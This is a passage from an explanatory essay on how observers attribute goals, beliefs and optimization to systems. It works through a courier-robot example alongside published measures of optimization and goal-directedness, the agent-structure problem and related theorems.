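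The same argument works in general. If a planner and reward fit the behavior, we can run the planner on the reward to get the policy, then turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs with a few more lines of code. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the degenerate ones. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether the robot's reward function favors deliveries or penalizes them.

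This argument assumes a reasonable programming language. One could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the engineer's description, but that would assume the answer in advance.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that for real people, the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of this bias would have to explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. Participants who were asked about Allais's choices gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

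Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that their result still holds if we also count the time a program takes to run. If we require the reward and the planner to be about equally complex, we can still fit the robot's behavior by saying that it wants nothing on some days and never makes a mistake on the others.

Simplicity may still be evidence that the robot's behavior has a structure we could describe with a goal. If the robot finds good routes in a thousand towns, the shortest program for its policy probably contains a map reader, a search for routes and a test for successful delivery, because a list of all the routes would be longer. But an observer can call the whole program the planner and set the reward to zero, so we need another reason to treat the test for delivery as what the robot wants.

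Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want and how well they reason, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### Choosing the utility function in advance

The simplest precaution is to write down the utility function before watching the robot. Suppose the function correctly predicts the robot's route on 10 mornings in a row. If the robot had been choosing between two routes by tossing a coin, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. But if we had written down 1,024 functions, one for each possible sequence of routes, one of them would have been certain to fit. So we also have to count how many functions we tried.

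This rules out a utility function that we can only write once we know what happened. But we can often write a trivial utility function in advance. If the robot runs a computer program, we can put a copy of the program inside the function, which then gives 1 to the action the robot is about to take. The copy makes this prediction, and giving the predicted action a utility of 1 adds nothing to it.

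The stone passes this test, because we can write down the goal "be as low as possible" before dropping it. The robot also doesn't become an agent when somebody writes down its utility function. The test concerns the observer's evidence, so it can give us a reason to believe a description, but it doesn't settle what makes the description true.

### Limiting what utility may depend on

Trivial utility functions depend on the object's own actions or on whole histories. Suppose we allow only functions of the present state of the world, and add up the utility over time. The twitching robot swings its arm from left to right and back, although it could hold the arm still. If one position had higher utility, a robot maximizing the total would keep its arm there. The only functions that fit the swinging give both positions the same utility, and they would fit a motionless arm equally well.

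The stone still qualifies as an agent under this limit, because its height is part of the present state. The limit also excludes some things we would want to call agents, such as a robot that wants to deliver parcels in the order they came in, or anyone who cares about keeping a promise, because what they want depends on history. Shah objected that functions of the present state can't capture everything of interest, and that there is no reason to assume AI systems will have them.

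An observer can also get around the limit by describing the state differently. If the state includes a log of past actions, the observer can use all the trivial functions again. Whether the robot passes therefore depends on both the robot and what the observer counts as part of the state.

### Changing the environment

The stone finally fails when something gets in its way. If we put a shelf under it, it stops there, even if rolling an inch would take it over the edge. But if we close the bridge and tell the courier robot, it takes the detour.

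The same test separates a robot that twitches because a random number generator drives its motors from one that wants to twitch as much as possible. The first will let its battery run down, while the second will protect it. A utility function can fit the first robot even when it stops, by assigning 1 to stopping at exactly that moment. But if we choose a function in one environment and keep it in another, it can turn out to be wrong. Shah accepted that saying something maximizes utility isn't an empty claim when it covers what the thing would do in other circumstances.

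How an object would behave in other circumstances is a fact about the object, but the observer still chooses which circumstances to test and what counts as success. For example, a robot may cope with closed bridges but be helpless in snow, so whether it succeeds depends on which of these the observer tests.

But changing the environment can't separate the pairs in the table. If the robot reaches the customer by ferry when both the bridge and the detour are closed, it may want deliveries and be good at planning, or want to avoid them and be terrible at planning. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker hand. Alice calls with a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he has the other two tens. Bob has been betting confidently. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think,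 based on his manner, that he has the tens. Even if we showed her Bob's cards and watched what she did, we could infer what she wants only by assuming that she is trying to get it.

### Dennett's test

Daniel Dennett asks whether treating something as an agent helps us to predict it. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) describes his three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. In the design stance, we work out what its program will calculate. In the intentional stance, we treat it as an opponent who knows the rules and wants to win. To take the intentional stance toward an object, we first work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. We then predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

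For Dennett, anything whose behavior we can reliably predict in this way is a believer. The stone doesn't qualify in any interesting sense, because the law of gravity predicts its fall just as well. The trivial utility function fails too, because all its predictions come from a copy of the object or from hindsight. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework determines which descriptions are consistent with a policy, but not which are worth using.

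beim Graben tests the idea on a physics experiment. When researchers floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field, the spheres formed snake-like chains. After one chain picked up a plastic bead, which became its "head", it swam around erratically and collected loose spheres, growing and speeding up as it did so. It is hard to watch this without thinking of a hungry predator. But hunger should lead us to expect that the chain will turn toward nearby spheres. If it only bumps into them as it wanders, "hungry" predicts no more than "moving and sticky" would. The intentional stance would then work a little, but for the wrong reasons, a possibility that Dennett allows.

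Dennett also argues that his test doesn't make belief depend on the observer. He imagines Martians who can predict the stock market by tracking every particle on Wall Street, without using the intentional stance. People would still be believers, he says, because the Martians would be missing patterns in human behavior that are "perfectly objective", though visible only from that stance. This is plausible, because a short description that predicts a person's behavior would still do so if nobody used it. But its usefulness depends on the observer, since the Martians can predict behavior without it and we can't.

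The description of the robot as hating deliveries also passes this test, because its reversed reward and reversed planner make exactly the same predictions as the engineer's description.

### Charity

Dennett's procedure also requires starting with what the object ought to believe and want. Donald Davidson and David Lewis defended similar requirements in the 1970s, in their work on "radical interpretation", the problem of working out a stranger's beliefs, desires and language from scratch. Davidson's principle of charity is that the interpreter should treat the stranger as consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards. In Lewis's version, the interpreter should credit the stranger with the beliefs and desires he ought to have given his life history, which allows for mistakes when his evidence was misleading.

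Charity rules out describing the robot as hating deliveries, because it would then have to be wrong about almost every choice it makes. It also rules out describing the robot as never making a mistake, because it would then have to value going to a closed bridge on Mondays for no apparent reason. But charity doesn't always leave a single description. It can be reasonable to describe the robot as confident, and also reasonable to describe it as doubtful and valuing deliveries less when the bridge is closed.

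Too much charity also credits agents with reasoning they haven't done. Someone can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. McGregor and colleagues point out that their framework can't distinguish these beliefs, because both are true in exactly the same circumstances.

For Davidson and Lewis, charity is part of what it means to have beliefs and desires, so an interpreter who applies it correctly is still learning facts about the stranger. This is less convincing if interpreters have different standards, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. With a robot, we can ask what its designers built it to do, but then its desires depend partly on its history.

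Charity can also rule out the true description. Suppose a vandal reprograms the robot to lose parcels but makes a sign error, so that it calculates how well each route would serve this goal and then picks the worst. It will deliver parcels as reliably as before. Charity, combined with any test of the robot's behavior, favors the description on which it wants to deliver parcels, but its code contains the goal of losing them. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that reading an agent's algorithm might settle cases like this, provided that we know what its variables stand for. A variable named "parcels lost" is good evidence only if the robot uses it to keep track of lost parcels.

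## Measuring optimization and the pursuit of a goal

The vandalized robot delivers parcels reliably, although its code contains the goal of losing them. We can still ask how strongly it steers parcels toward doorsteps. Optimization depends on an ordering of outcomes, which an observer can supply because, as *Values* points out, nothing inside the system has to represent it.

To measure optimization, we need a set of possible outcomes, an ordering that ranks them, and a baseline. The baseline gives the probability each outcome would have if the system did nothing, or did whatever we regard as the default. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses this setup to compare several proposed measures. According to *Order-theoretic optimization*, the ordering has to be complete and transitive, so a robot's preferences wouldn't qualify if they left some pairs of outcomes unranked.

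### Counting bits

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*. We take the probability, under the baseline, of an outcome at least as good as the actual one, and convert it to bits:

bits = log₂ [1 ÷ P(an outcome at least as good)]

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes, all equally likely under the baseline. A system that achieves the best one scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. If it achieves the fourth best, four outcomes are at least as good, so the baseline probability of doing at least that well is 4/1,024 and the score is 8 bits. If the system ranks the best four outcomes equally, achieving any of them also scores 8 bits. The worst outcome always scores 0.

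The score depends heavily on the baseline. Here are the scores for the courier robot's three outcomes under three baselines. In the first, the robot tosses a coin to choose its route, and the bridge is open with probability 0.7. In the second, there is no robot, but a neighbor sometimes carries the parcel, which arrives early with probability 1/16 and on time with probability 3/16. In the third, the parcel stays in the depot.

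| Outcome | Coin toss | Neighbor | Parcel stays in depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early delivery | 1.51 bits | 4 bits | infinite |
| On-time delivery | 0.23 bits | 2 bits | infinite |
| No delivery | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The infinite scores arise because the third baseline assigns zero probability to a delivery. All of these baselines are legitimate, but the coin toss measures only the effect of the robot's choice of route, while the others also include the effect of its carrying the parcel.

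The measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so it can rank actions differently from expected utility. Suppose the chance of an open bridge is 0.55 and we use the neighbor as the baseline. The bridge then scores an average of 0.55 × 4 = 2.2 bits and the detour scores 2, but the detour has the higher expected utility, 0.6 compared with 0.55. An engineer who rewarded the robot for bits would make it take the bridge too often.

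In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader compared two tasks that each require a string of 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighboring digits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string has to sound like a good song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although most people would find it harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we can see a short program that solves it. Someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed would find the first task harder than the song. His reply is a fair defense of bits as a measure of how small a target the system hit, but it implies that bits don't measure the work or intelligence needed to hit it.

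Another commenter imagined an AI system whose only goal is that a certain coin won't land heads on its next toss. Tails was already 50% likely, so the system can score at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then uses the energy of a star to check that the coin is gone.

A third objection is that a high score isn't always evidence of an optimizer. An outcome that scores 10 bits has only a 1 in 1,024 chance under the baseline. But if we know that any optimizer in that situation would have scored at least 100 bits, the outcome is evidence that there wasn't one. To judge whether there was an optimizer, we have to compare how probable the outcome is with one and without one.

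### Returning to a target after a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines optimization by robustness rather than improbability. An optimizing system is a physical process that predictably moves toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much broader set, called the basin, even if disturbed along the way. Flint treats the process as a whole and doesn't separate an agent from the thing it optimizes.

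A ball in a long valley qualifies as an optimizing system, though it optimizes its height and not its position along the valley. It rolls to the valley floor from anywhere on the slopes, and if we push it partway up, it rolls back. If we push it along the floor, it stays where we left it.

A tree also qualifies if we include the soil, air and sunlight it grows in. The system moves from a seed toward a mature tree, and keeps doing so after someone breaks off a branch. No part of the tree needs to have beliefs or desires for this to be true.

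A thermostat, its heater and the room together count as an optimizing system. If someone opens a window for a minute, the temperature falls and then returns to 20 degrees. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the temperature doesn't recover, so that change puts the system outside its basin of attraction, the set of states from which it returns to 20 degrees. We don't have to decide whether the agent is the thermostat alone or the thermostat with its designers.

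Flint's definition handles the coin better than measuring optimization in bits does, because the system that vaporized the coin will reach its target despite almost any disturbance. The definition works less well for a program that finds the best route by solving a single equation. The program doesn't move toward its answer from worse ones, so it is unclear what the basin would be. The definition also sorts configurations only into targets and non-targets, so it can't rank early delivery above on-time delivery.

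It also doesn't entirely avoid the need for a baseline, because we need some way of measuring size to say that the target set is small. The ball's score depends on which baseline we choose. If we divide the valley's width into 1,024 equally likely positions and the ball ends at the lowest, it scores 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, but if the baseline is what balls normally do in valleys, it scores 0. *Defining optimization* describes cases like this as boring optimization, since most people are interested in optimization that is surprising or impressive. The second baseline captures that judgment by taking the laws of motion for granted, but if we took the robot's program for granted in the same way, the robot would score close to 0 too.

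### When the agent's map is wrong

Neither definition refers to beliefs. This makes them convenient to apply to trees, but it also means that the outcome's score can be a poor measure of how well an agent chose.

Suppose one robot has an out-of-date map that gives it a credence of 0.95 that the bridge is open. It calculates an expected utility of 0.95 for the bridge and 0.6 for the detour, so it takes the bridge, which is closed. A second robot has a credence of only 0.1 that the bridge is open and tries to take the detour, but its steering jams and it ends up at the bridge, which happens to be open. We can score the outcomes in bits against the neighbor baseline. We can also score each robot's route by the probability that a coin toss would pick a route with at least as high an expected utility by that robot's own calculation.

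| | Outcome | Score for the outcome | Score for the route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with the false map | no delivery | 0 | 1 bit |
| Robot with the jammed steering | early delivery | 4 bits | 0 |

Only the outcome score matters to a customer. Someone deciding which robot to repair, and how, also needs the other score, because the first robot needs a new map and the second needs mechanical repairs.

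To score the route, we need evidence of the robot's beliefs that is independent of its choices, such as the map in its memory. If we inferred its beliefs by assuming that its choices maximize expected utility, every choice would receive the top score. *Values* notes that when an agent's world-model is wrong, it may also be unclear how its values apply to the actual world, and so how well it has done. For instance, if the robot's map showed a river crossing that never existed, its ranking of routes would include one that corresponds to no real outcome.

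We could also score the choice using an observer's probabilities instead of the robot's. An observer who has read the closure notice would give the bridge an expected utility of 0 and score the first robot's choice at 0 bits. All three scores are legitimate, so anyone reporting how well an agent optimizes has to say whose beliefs they used.

### Agent or device?

A robot can score well on any of these measures by accident, so researchers have also tried to measure goal-directedness, the degree to which the pursuit of a goal explains or predicts what a system does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of hypothesis. A device hypothesis describes a system by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs. An agent hypothesis describes it by a goal, and predicts that it will usually take the best action for that goal. If the two kinds are equally likely at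 the start, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) ÷ [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)]

Suppose we have a log of 10 mornings. The traffic bulletin put the chance of an open bridge above 0.6 on five of them and below 0.6 on the other five, and the robot always took the better route. The device hypothesis is that the robot has some fixed chance of taking the bridge after each kind of bulletin, with all values of each chance equally likely. The probability of five identical choices is then 1/6 for each kind of bulletin, or 1/36 for the whole log. The agent hypothesis is that the robot wants deliveries and picks the worse route at some unknown error rate, with all rates between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of 10 correct choices is then 1/11. If we considered the two hypotheses equally likely before seeing the log, the probability that the robot is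 an agent is now (1/11) ÷ (1/11 + 1/36), or about 0.77.

If the 10 bulletins had all given different chances, and the device hypothesis needed a separate response to each, that hypothesis would give the log a probability of only 1/1,024. The probability of an agent would rise to 0.99. The agent hypothesis gains its advantage because one goal predicts many responses. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposed moves in the Go program AlphaGo. The network can play well without looking ahead, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

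The experimenters tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. As a device, the triangle could respond to what was in front of it and to its last move, while as an agent it could want to reach any one of the balloons. The experimenters chose the triangle's paths themselves. The table shows how surprising each path was under the two kinds of hypothesis, measured as the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the kind with the lower number fits the path better.

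| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

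Except for the random path, these verdicts match what most people would probably say, although Orseau and colleagues left a comparison with human judgments for later work. The method gives the random path a 92% chance of being a device, but a hypothesis that treated all four directions as equally likely at every step would have had a surprise of only 138.6, lower than that of either the device or the agent hypothesis. The method only compares the two kinds of hypothesis, so it can't show that both are poor.

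Whether an object counts as an agent also depends on the list of goals. One could describe the wall-following triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but that goal wasn't on the list. The triangle that changed balloons counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues added hypotheses in which the goal can change. Without them, the agent's surprise rises to 92.1 and the device hypothesis is favored. Adding goals can also lower the probability that an object is an agent. If we split the agent hypothesis for the courier robot equally among four goals, and its choices suited the other three only half the time, its probability of being an agent would fall from 0.77 to about 0.45.

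One could include every goal and every rule that a computer program can express, giving shorter programs more weight. But a device hypothesis can then contain a general-purpose planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs that take a long time to run. This creates the opposite problem, because the planning in agent hypotheses isn't penalized, and everything may start to look like an agent. They propose offsetting this by penalizing long goals twice as heavily, but the size of that penalty is a choice that affects the answer.

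A robot that took the worse route on all 10 mornings would also score 0.77. The method allows every error rate from 0 to 1, and with two routes, an error rate of 1 predicts this robot as well as an error rate of 0 predicts the first robot. This symmetry is weaker on the grid, where ruling out the best direction usually leaves several others. A high probability of being an agent therefore doesn't imply that the system is good at reaching the goal in question, or that it wants to reach it.

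### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between two categories with a continuous score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is calculated from a causal model of the environment, the variables that might be decisions, a policy, and a utility function that the policy might be optimizing.

To calculate MEG, we first predict what an agent with that utility function would do. We don't want to assume that it is perfectly competent, so we consider every level of expected utility that some policy could reach. For each level we take the most random policy that reaches it, because this policy assumes nothing about the agent except its goal and its degree of success. For a single choice, the policy gives each action *a* a probability proportional to

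e^(β × EU(*a*)).

The number β measures competence. At β = 0 the actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. A negative β favors worse actions. MEG is the predictive success of the best of these policies, compared with guessing at random:

MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(action taken) − log(1 ÷ number of actions)]

The average is over what the system actually does. With several decisions, we add up the terms.

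Suppose the robot can take the bridge, with an expected utility of 0.7, or the detour, with 0.6, and takes the bridge 90% of the time. The policy that predicts it best also takes the bridge 90% of the time, which requires a β of about 22. The score is

0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 + log 2 = 0.368.

The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but with natural logarithms, so that 0.693 nats make one bit. Other policies score as follows:

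| How often the robot takes the better route | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.368 |
| 80% | 0.193 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.368 |
| 0% | 0.693 |

Multiplying all the utilities by 10 would reduce the best β to about 2.2 and leave the scores unchanged. This improves on a simpler method that fixes β at 1, which makes a mouse that always goes to the cheese seem more goal-directed if we double the utility of cheese. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that MEG is zero for any utility function the system can't affect. The maximum MEG grows with the number of decisions and options, since a longer record can contain more evidence. Over 10 mornings it would be 6.93.

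The table is symmetrical, so a policy that minimizes a utility function scores as high as one that maximizes it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the policy's performance is to be accidental, and consistent failure is also unlikely to be accidental. They mention that one could make the score negative when a policy does worse than chance. That would help when we have a particular utility function in mind, but not when we are looking for the best-fitting one, because the policy would get the full positive score for the reversed function.

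False beliefs cause a related problem. Suppose the bridge closes for the season, but the robot relies on its old map and still drives there every morning. If the causal model treats the bridge as closed, the robot always takes the worse route and scores 0.693 with respect to deliveries. A well-informed robot would get the same score, but the policy that best predicts this robot's behavior is one that avoids deliveries. To describe the robot correctly, we would have to calculate expected utility from its map.

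When the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest score for any function in a chosen class. This class can't be too broad, because if utility may depend on the system's own actions, a trivial function that rewards whatever the system does gives every deterministic policy the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore define utility over variables such as the state of the environment and exclude actions. But the score can be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the variable that the system is optimizing.

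MEG also can't always separate goals from means. If the robot affects a customer's mood only through the delivery time, its score for the delivery time must be at least as high as its score for the mood. An observer who can't measure next week's mood can therefore find evidence of the robot's goal in today's delivery times, but that evidence doesn't show whether the goal is the delivery time or the mood.

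MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid where the agent walks along a cliff to a goal while the wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. They made a policy choose wrong actions at increasing rates.

| Error rate | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall toward zero, as they should. They then gave policies no errors and made the goal easier by adding more goal squares.

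| Number of goal squares | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies do well on an easy goal and success is therefore weaker evidence of trying. It rises slightly at the last step. The other score stays high because the policies head for the nearest goal squares, so they also do well on a narrower goal that is harder to reach by chance. In the first row, the best reward found scores less than the actual one, so the search missed the true best. The search uses a neural network and guarantees only a lower bound.

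The score of 2.4 at an error rate of 0.1 is surprisingly low next to 37.8 for a policy without errors. This is probably because MEG models agents as making minor mistakes more often than serious ones, while this policy errs as often at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues' agent hypotheses would have fitted it well, since their errors are equally likely in every state. So even a measure that allows for mistakes depends on an assumption about what kind of mistakes agents make.

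Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing behavior after interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from those that fit only familiar conditions, but they leave this for future work.

### Comparing ways of producing a policy

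Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, draw many utility functions at random so that they don't have to choose one. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting that policy by picking a random reward function and finding a policy that is optimal for it, divided by the probability of getting it by picking actions at random.

Suppose the robot can be in two places, the depot and the doorstep, and in each it can stay or move to the other. This gives four policies. If we give each place a random reward, the optimal policy is to go to the place with the higher reward and stay there.

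| Policy | Chance with random actions | Chance with random rewards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the doorstep and stay | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Go to the depot and stay | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Never move | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

We should be careful in interpreting the zero for "always move", since a working courier has to go back and forth. If the description of each state included whether the robot is carrying a parcel, going back and forth could be optimal.

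The ratio does not distinguish maximizing a reward function from minimizing one. Xu and Rivera draw rewards uniformly between −1 and 1, so every reward function is as likely as its negative, and a policy that minimizes one maximizes the other. A robot whose goal is to reach the doorstep but that always goes the wrong way therefore scores 2, the same as one that gets there.

Larger environments have too many policies to list, so Xu and Rivera generate half their policies by each method and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy a probability *p* of having come from a random reward, the ratio is *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). In the example, *p* would be 2/3 for the first two policies. They also use sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most places, as a stand-in for simple goals.

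The first experiment used 10,000 small environments, each with 10 states and four actions, including staying put. The most useful clue for the classifier was whether a policy stayed put. Policies produced from rewards did so less often and tended to reach states with more exits, as earlier work on optimal policies had predicted. But the classifiers couldn't reliably separate sparse rewards from dense ones. When the effects of actions were random, the optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, which made them hard to tell from random ones.

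The second experiment used a simulated taxi that picks up and drops off passengers. A classifier could separate policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense ones. Xu and Rivera then took policies trained to drive the taxi properly and changed 70 to 80 of their actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings should have fallen, but they hardly changed. Xu and Rivera concluded that their classifiers were measuring something else, perhaps how often a policy stays put. They describe the taxi results as inconclusive and acknowledge the deeper difficulty that, outside toy examples, nobody has an agreed list of goal-directed policies against which to check a classifier.

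Another measure, by Vanessa Kosoy, treats success and failure differently. For a given goal and prior beliefs, we take the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the system, and subtract the length of the shortest description of the goal and the prior. The system's score is the largest difference over all goals and priors. If the robot can find good routes in a thousand towns, any program that does as well must be long, while "deliver the parcels" is short, so the score is high. A falling stone scores close to zero, because a program that does as well is about as short as the goal. A trivial utility function that contains a copy of the robot's program doesn't raise the score, because the goal is then as long as the program. The goal of losing parcels gives a low value too, because almost any program does at least as well at it as the robot.

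Kosoy's measure thus favors the engineer's description of the robot over the reversed one. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior and simplicity alone can't do this. The measure can because it assumes that only competence at a goal is evidence of having it, which is the kind of assumption they called normative. However, it would give the wrong answer for the vandalized robot. Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program for a task.

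## Checking what has to be inside the object

The vandalized robot delivers parcels just as it did before, so no measure of behavior can detect the sign error in its code. Someone has to look inside the robot to find it. But looking inside only helps if something there works as a belief or a goal, and an object could act like an agent without containing anything that does.

In 2019 Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. He suggested that such an architecture might consist of a world-model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal. *Agent-Structure Problem*, a topic page on the discussion forum LessWrong, similarly describes the structure as usually involving some search procedure.

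### The lookup table

Suppose an engineer makes a table listing the route the courier robot would take after every possible history of inputs. A second robot looks up its own history in the table and takes the listed route. It behaves exactly like the first robot, but it never calculates an expected utility.

If the robot gets one of four possible inputs each morning, the table needs more than a billion billion rows for the thirtieth morning alone. This makes the second robot impractical, but Garrabrant's question is about what is possible in principle.

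Garrabrant answered that something had to produce the table. The engineer filled it in by working out what the first robot would do. A program that prints every possible table doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to pick out the right one. Garrabrant therefore conjectured that the agent-like architecture must be in the object itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

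He wanted this to cover evolution too. A *Sphex* wasp always responds to the same stimulus in the same way, so any search for a good routine took place among its ancestors. One commenter pointed out that the conjecture is almost certainly true if a world-model can be anything that carries information about the world and a search can be any process that yields information about outcomes. With definitions that broad, however, the conjecture implies very little about the wasp.

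The answer also shifts the question from the robot to what produced its table. Knowing that an agent produced the second robot's table doesn't help us predict what the robot will do if the town builds a new bridge, because the table has no row for that bridge.

### A formal version

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, looks for conditions under which the object itself must have the structure. His working hypothesis is that the structure has three parts: a world-model that changes with new observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that selects among those results. He starts with a large class of policies and filters it:

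1. Run every policy in every environment of a varied class.
2. Discard any policy that falls too far short of ideal performance.
3. Discard any policy whose description is too long.

Altair then asks how much agent structure the remaining policies must have, on a scale where a lookup table might score 0 and an ideal agent scores 1. He hopes to show that the minimum score approaches 1 as the policies run longer, the permitted shortfall shrinks, and the length limit falls toward the length of an actual agent's description.

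The length limit rules out lookup tables, which need a row for every history. The class of environments has to be diverse because a simple rule may be enough in a narrow class. For example, keeping to the left wall solves every maze that has no loops.

Even so, the policies that remain may not be agents. A short program could be a collection of rules of thumb that happens to work well, and Altair allows that some policies might perform perfectly in the long run with no agent structure. In 2024 he didn't yet call his idea a conjecture, because most of its terms, including "agent structure", had no definition. LessWrong's page on the problem, last edited in March 2026, still presents it as a question. The theorems below cover only one of his three parts, the world-model.

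### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If this were true in the ordinary sense of "model", anything that controlled its surroundings well would need a world-model.

The theorem itself is much weaker. It guarantees only that there is an optimal regulator whose action is a deterministic function of the system's state, as Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. "Optimal" here means that the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, a measure of unpredictability.

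If the courier robot chooses its route by tossing a coin, the entropy of the outcome is 1.44 bits. If it always takes the bridge, the entropy is 0.88 bits, and if it always takes the detour, it is 0. So "always take the detour" is an optimal regulator. It is also a deterministic function of the state of the bridge, although it gives the same action for every state. In the theorem's sense this rule is a "model" of the river, yet a robot that followed it would behave no differently if the bridge fell down. (A robot that never leaves the depot is just as good a regulator, because entropy doesn't depend on whether the outcome is desirable.)

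Control theorists have a stronger result called the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains, under certain conditions a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates them. Suppose a steady crosswind pushes the robot sideways. To stay exactly on its line, the robot must keep steering against the wind even when its error is zero, so its controller must store a constant value that matches the wind. We can therefore infer something about what is inside the robot, but a stored constant is far less than a map of the town.

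### Inferring beliefs from a change of treatment

Richens and Everitt consider agents that keep choosing well when their environment changes. Levine explains the idea with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments and switches from one to the other at some threshold. Here is a version with numbers.

An infection has two types. Drug A can cure only type 1, and drug B can cure only type 2. The agent gets a utility of 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. An experimenter controls the probability that the patient has type 1, tells the agent what it is, and slowly raises it from 0. The agent prescribes B at first and switches to A when the probability reaches 0.4. At that point it must be indifferent, so

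0.4 × *a* = 0.6 × *b*,

where *a* is the chance it implicitly gives A of curing type 1, and *b* is the chance it gives B of curing type 2. It follows that *a* is 1.5 times *b*.

With a second experiment, the experimenter can find the actual values of the agent's estimates, *a* and *b*, without asking for them. The experimenter ensures that every type 1 infection responds to drug A, which makes *a* equal to 1. If the agent switches at a probability of 1/3, then 1/3 × 1 = 2/3 × *b*, so *b* is 0.5. In the first experiment, *a* was therefore 0.75.

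This works only because the experimenter knows the agent's utilities. If the agent cared more about curing type 2 infections, the same thresholds would imply different estimates.

Richens and Everitt prove a general version. If an agent's regret (its shortfall from the best possible expected utility) is at most δ after each of a large set of changes to its environment, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its utility. The model is exact if δ is zero, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find good policies after any of these changes.

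The changes include fixing a variable at some value, flipping it, and hiding an observation from the agent. The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the variables that its utility depends on, and that the best decision depends on what the environment is like. It also excludes a few finely balanced environments. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents whose actions change their environment, but they don't prove this.

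The thermostat has no such model, so if someone wires it to an air conditioner, it keeps chilling a cold room. As Levine points out, an agent that kept succeeding after changes like this would need to know which device does what.

That knowledge can be very slight, however. Suppose the thermostat has a switch marked "heater" and "air conditioner" that reverses its output. If someone sets the switch correctly, the thermostat works with either device. We could infer from how the switch changes the output that one device warms the room and the other cools it. The thermostat's policy contains this causal fact, but few people would say the thermostat understands it.

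### Chains of sub-goals

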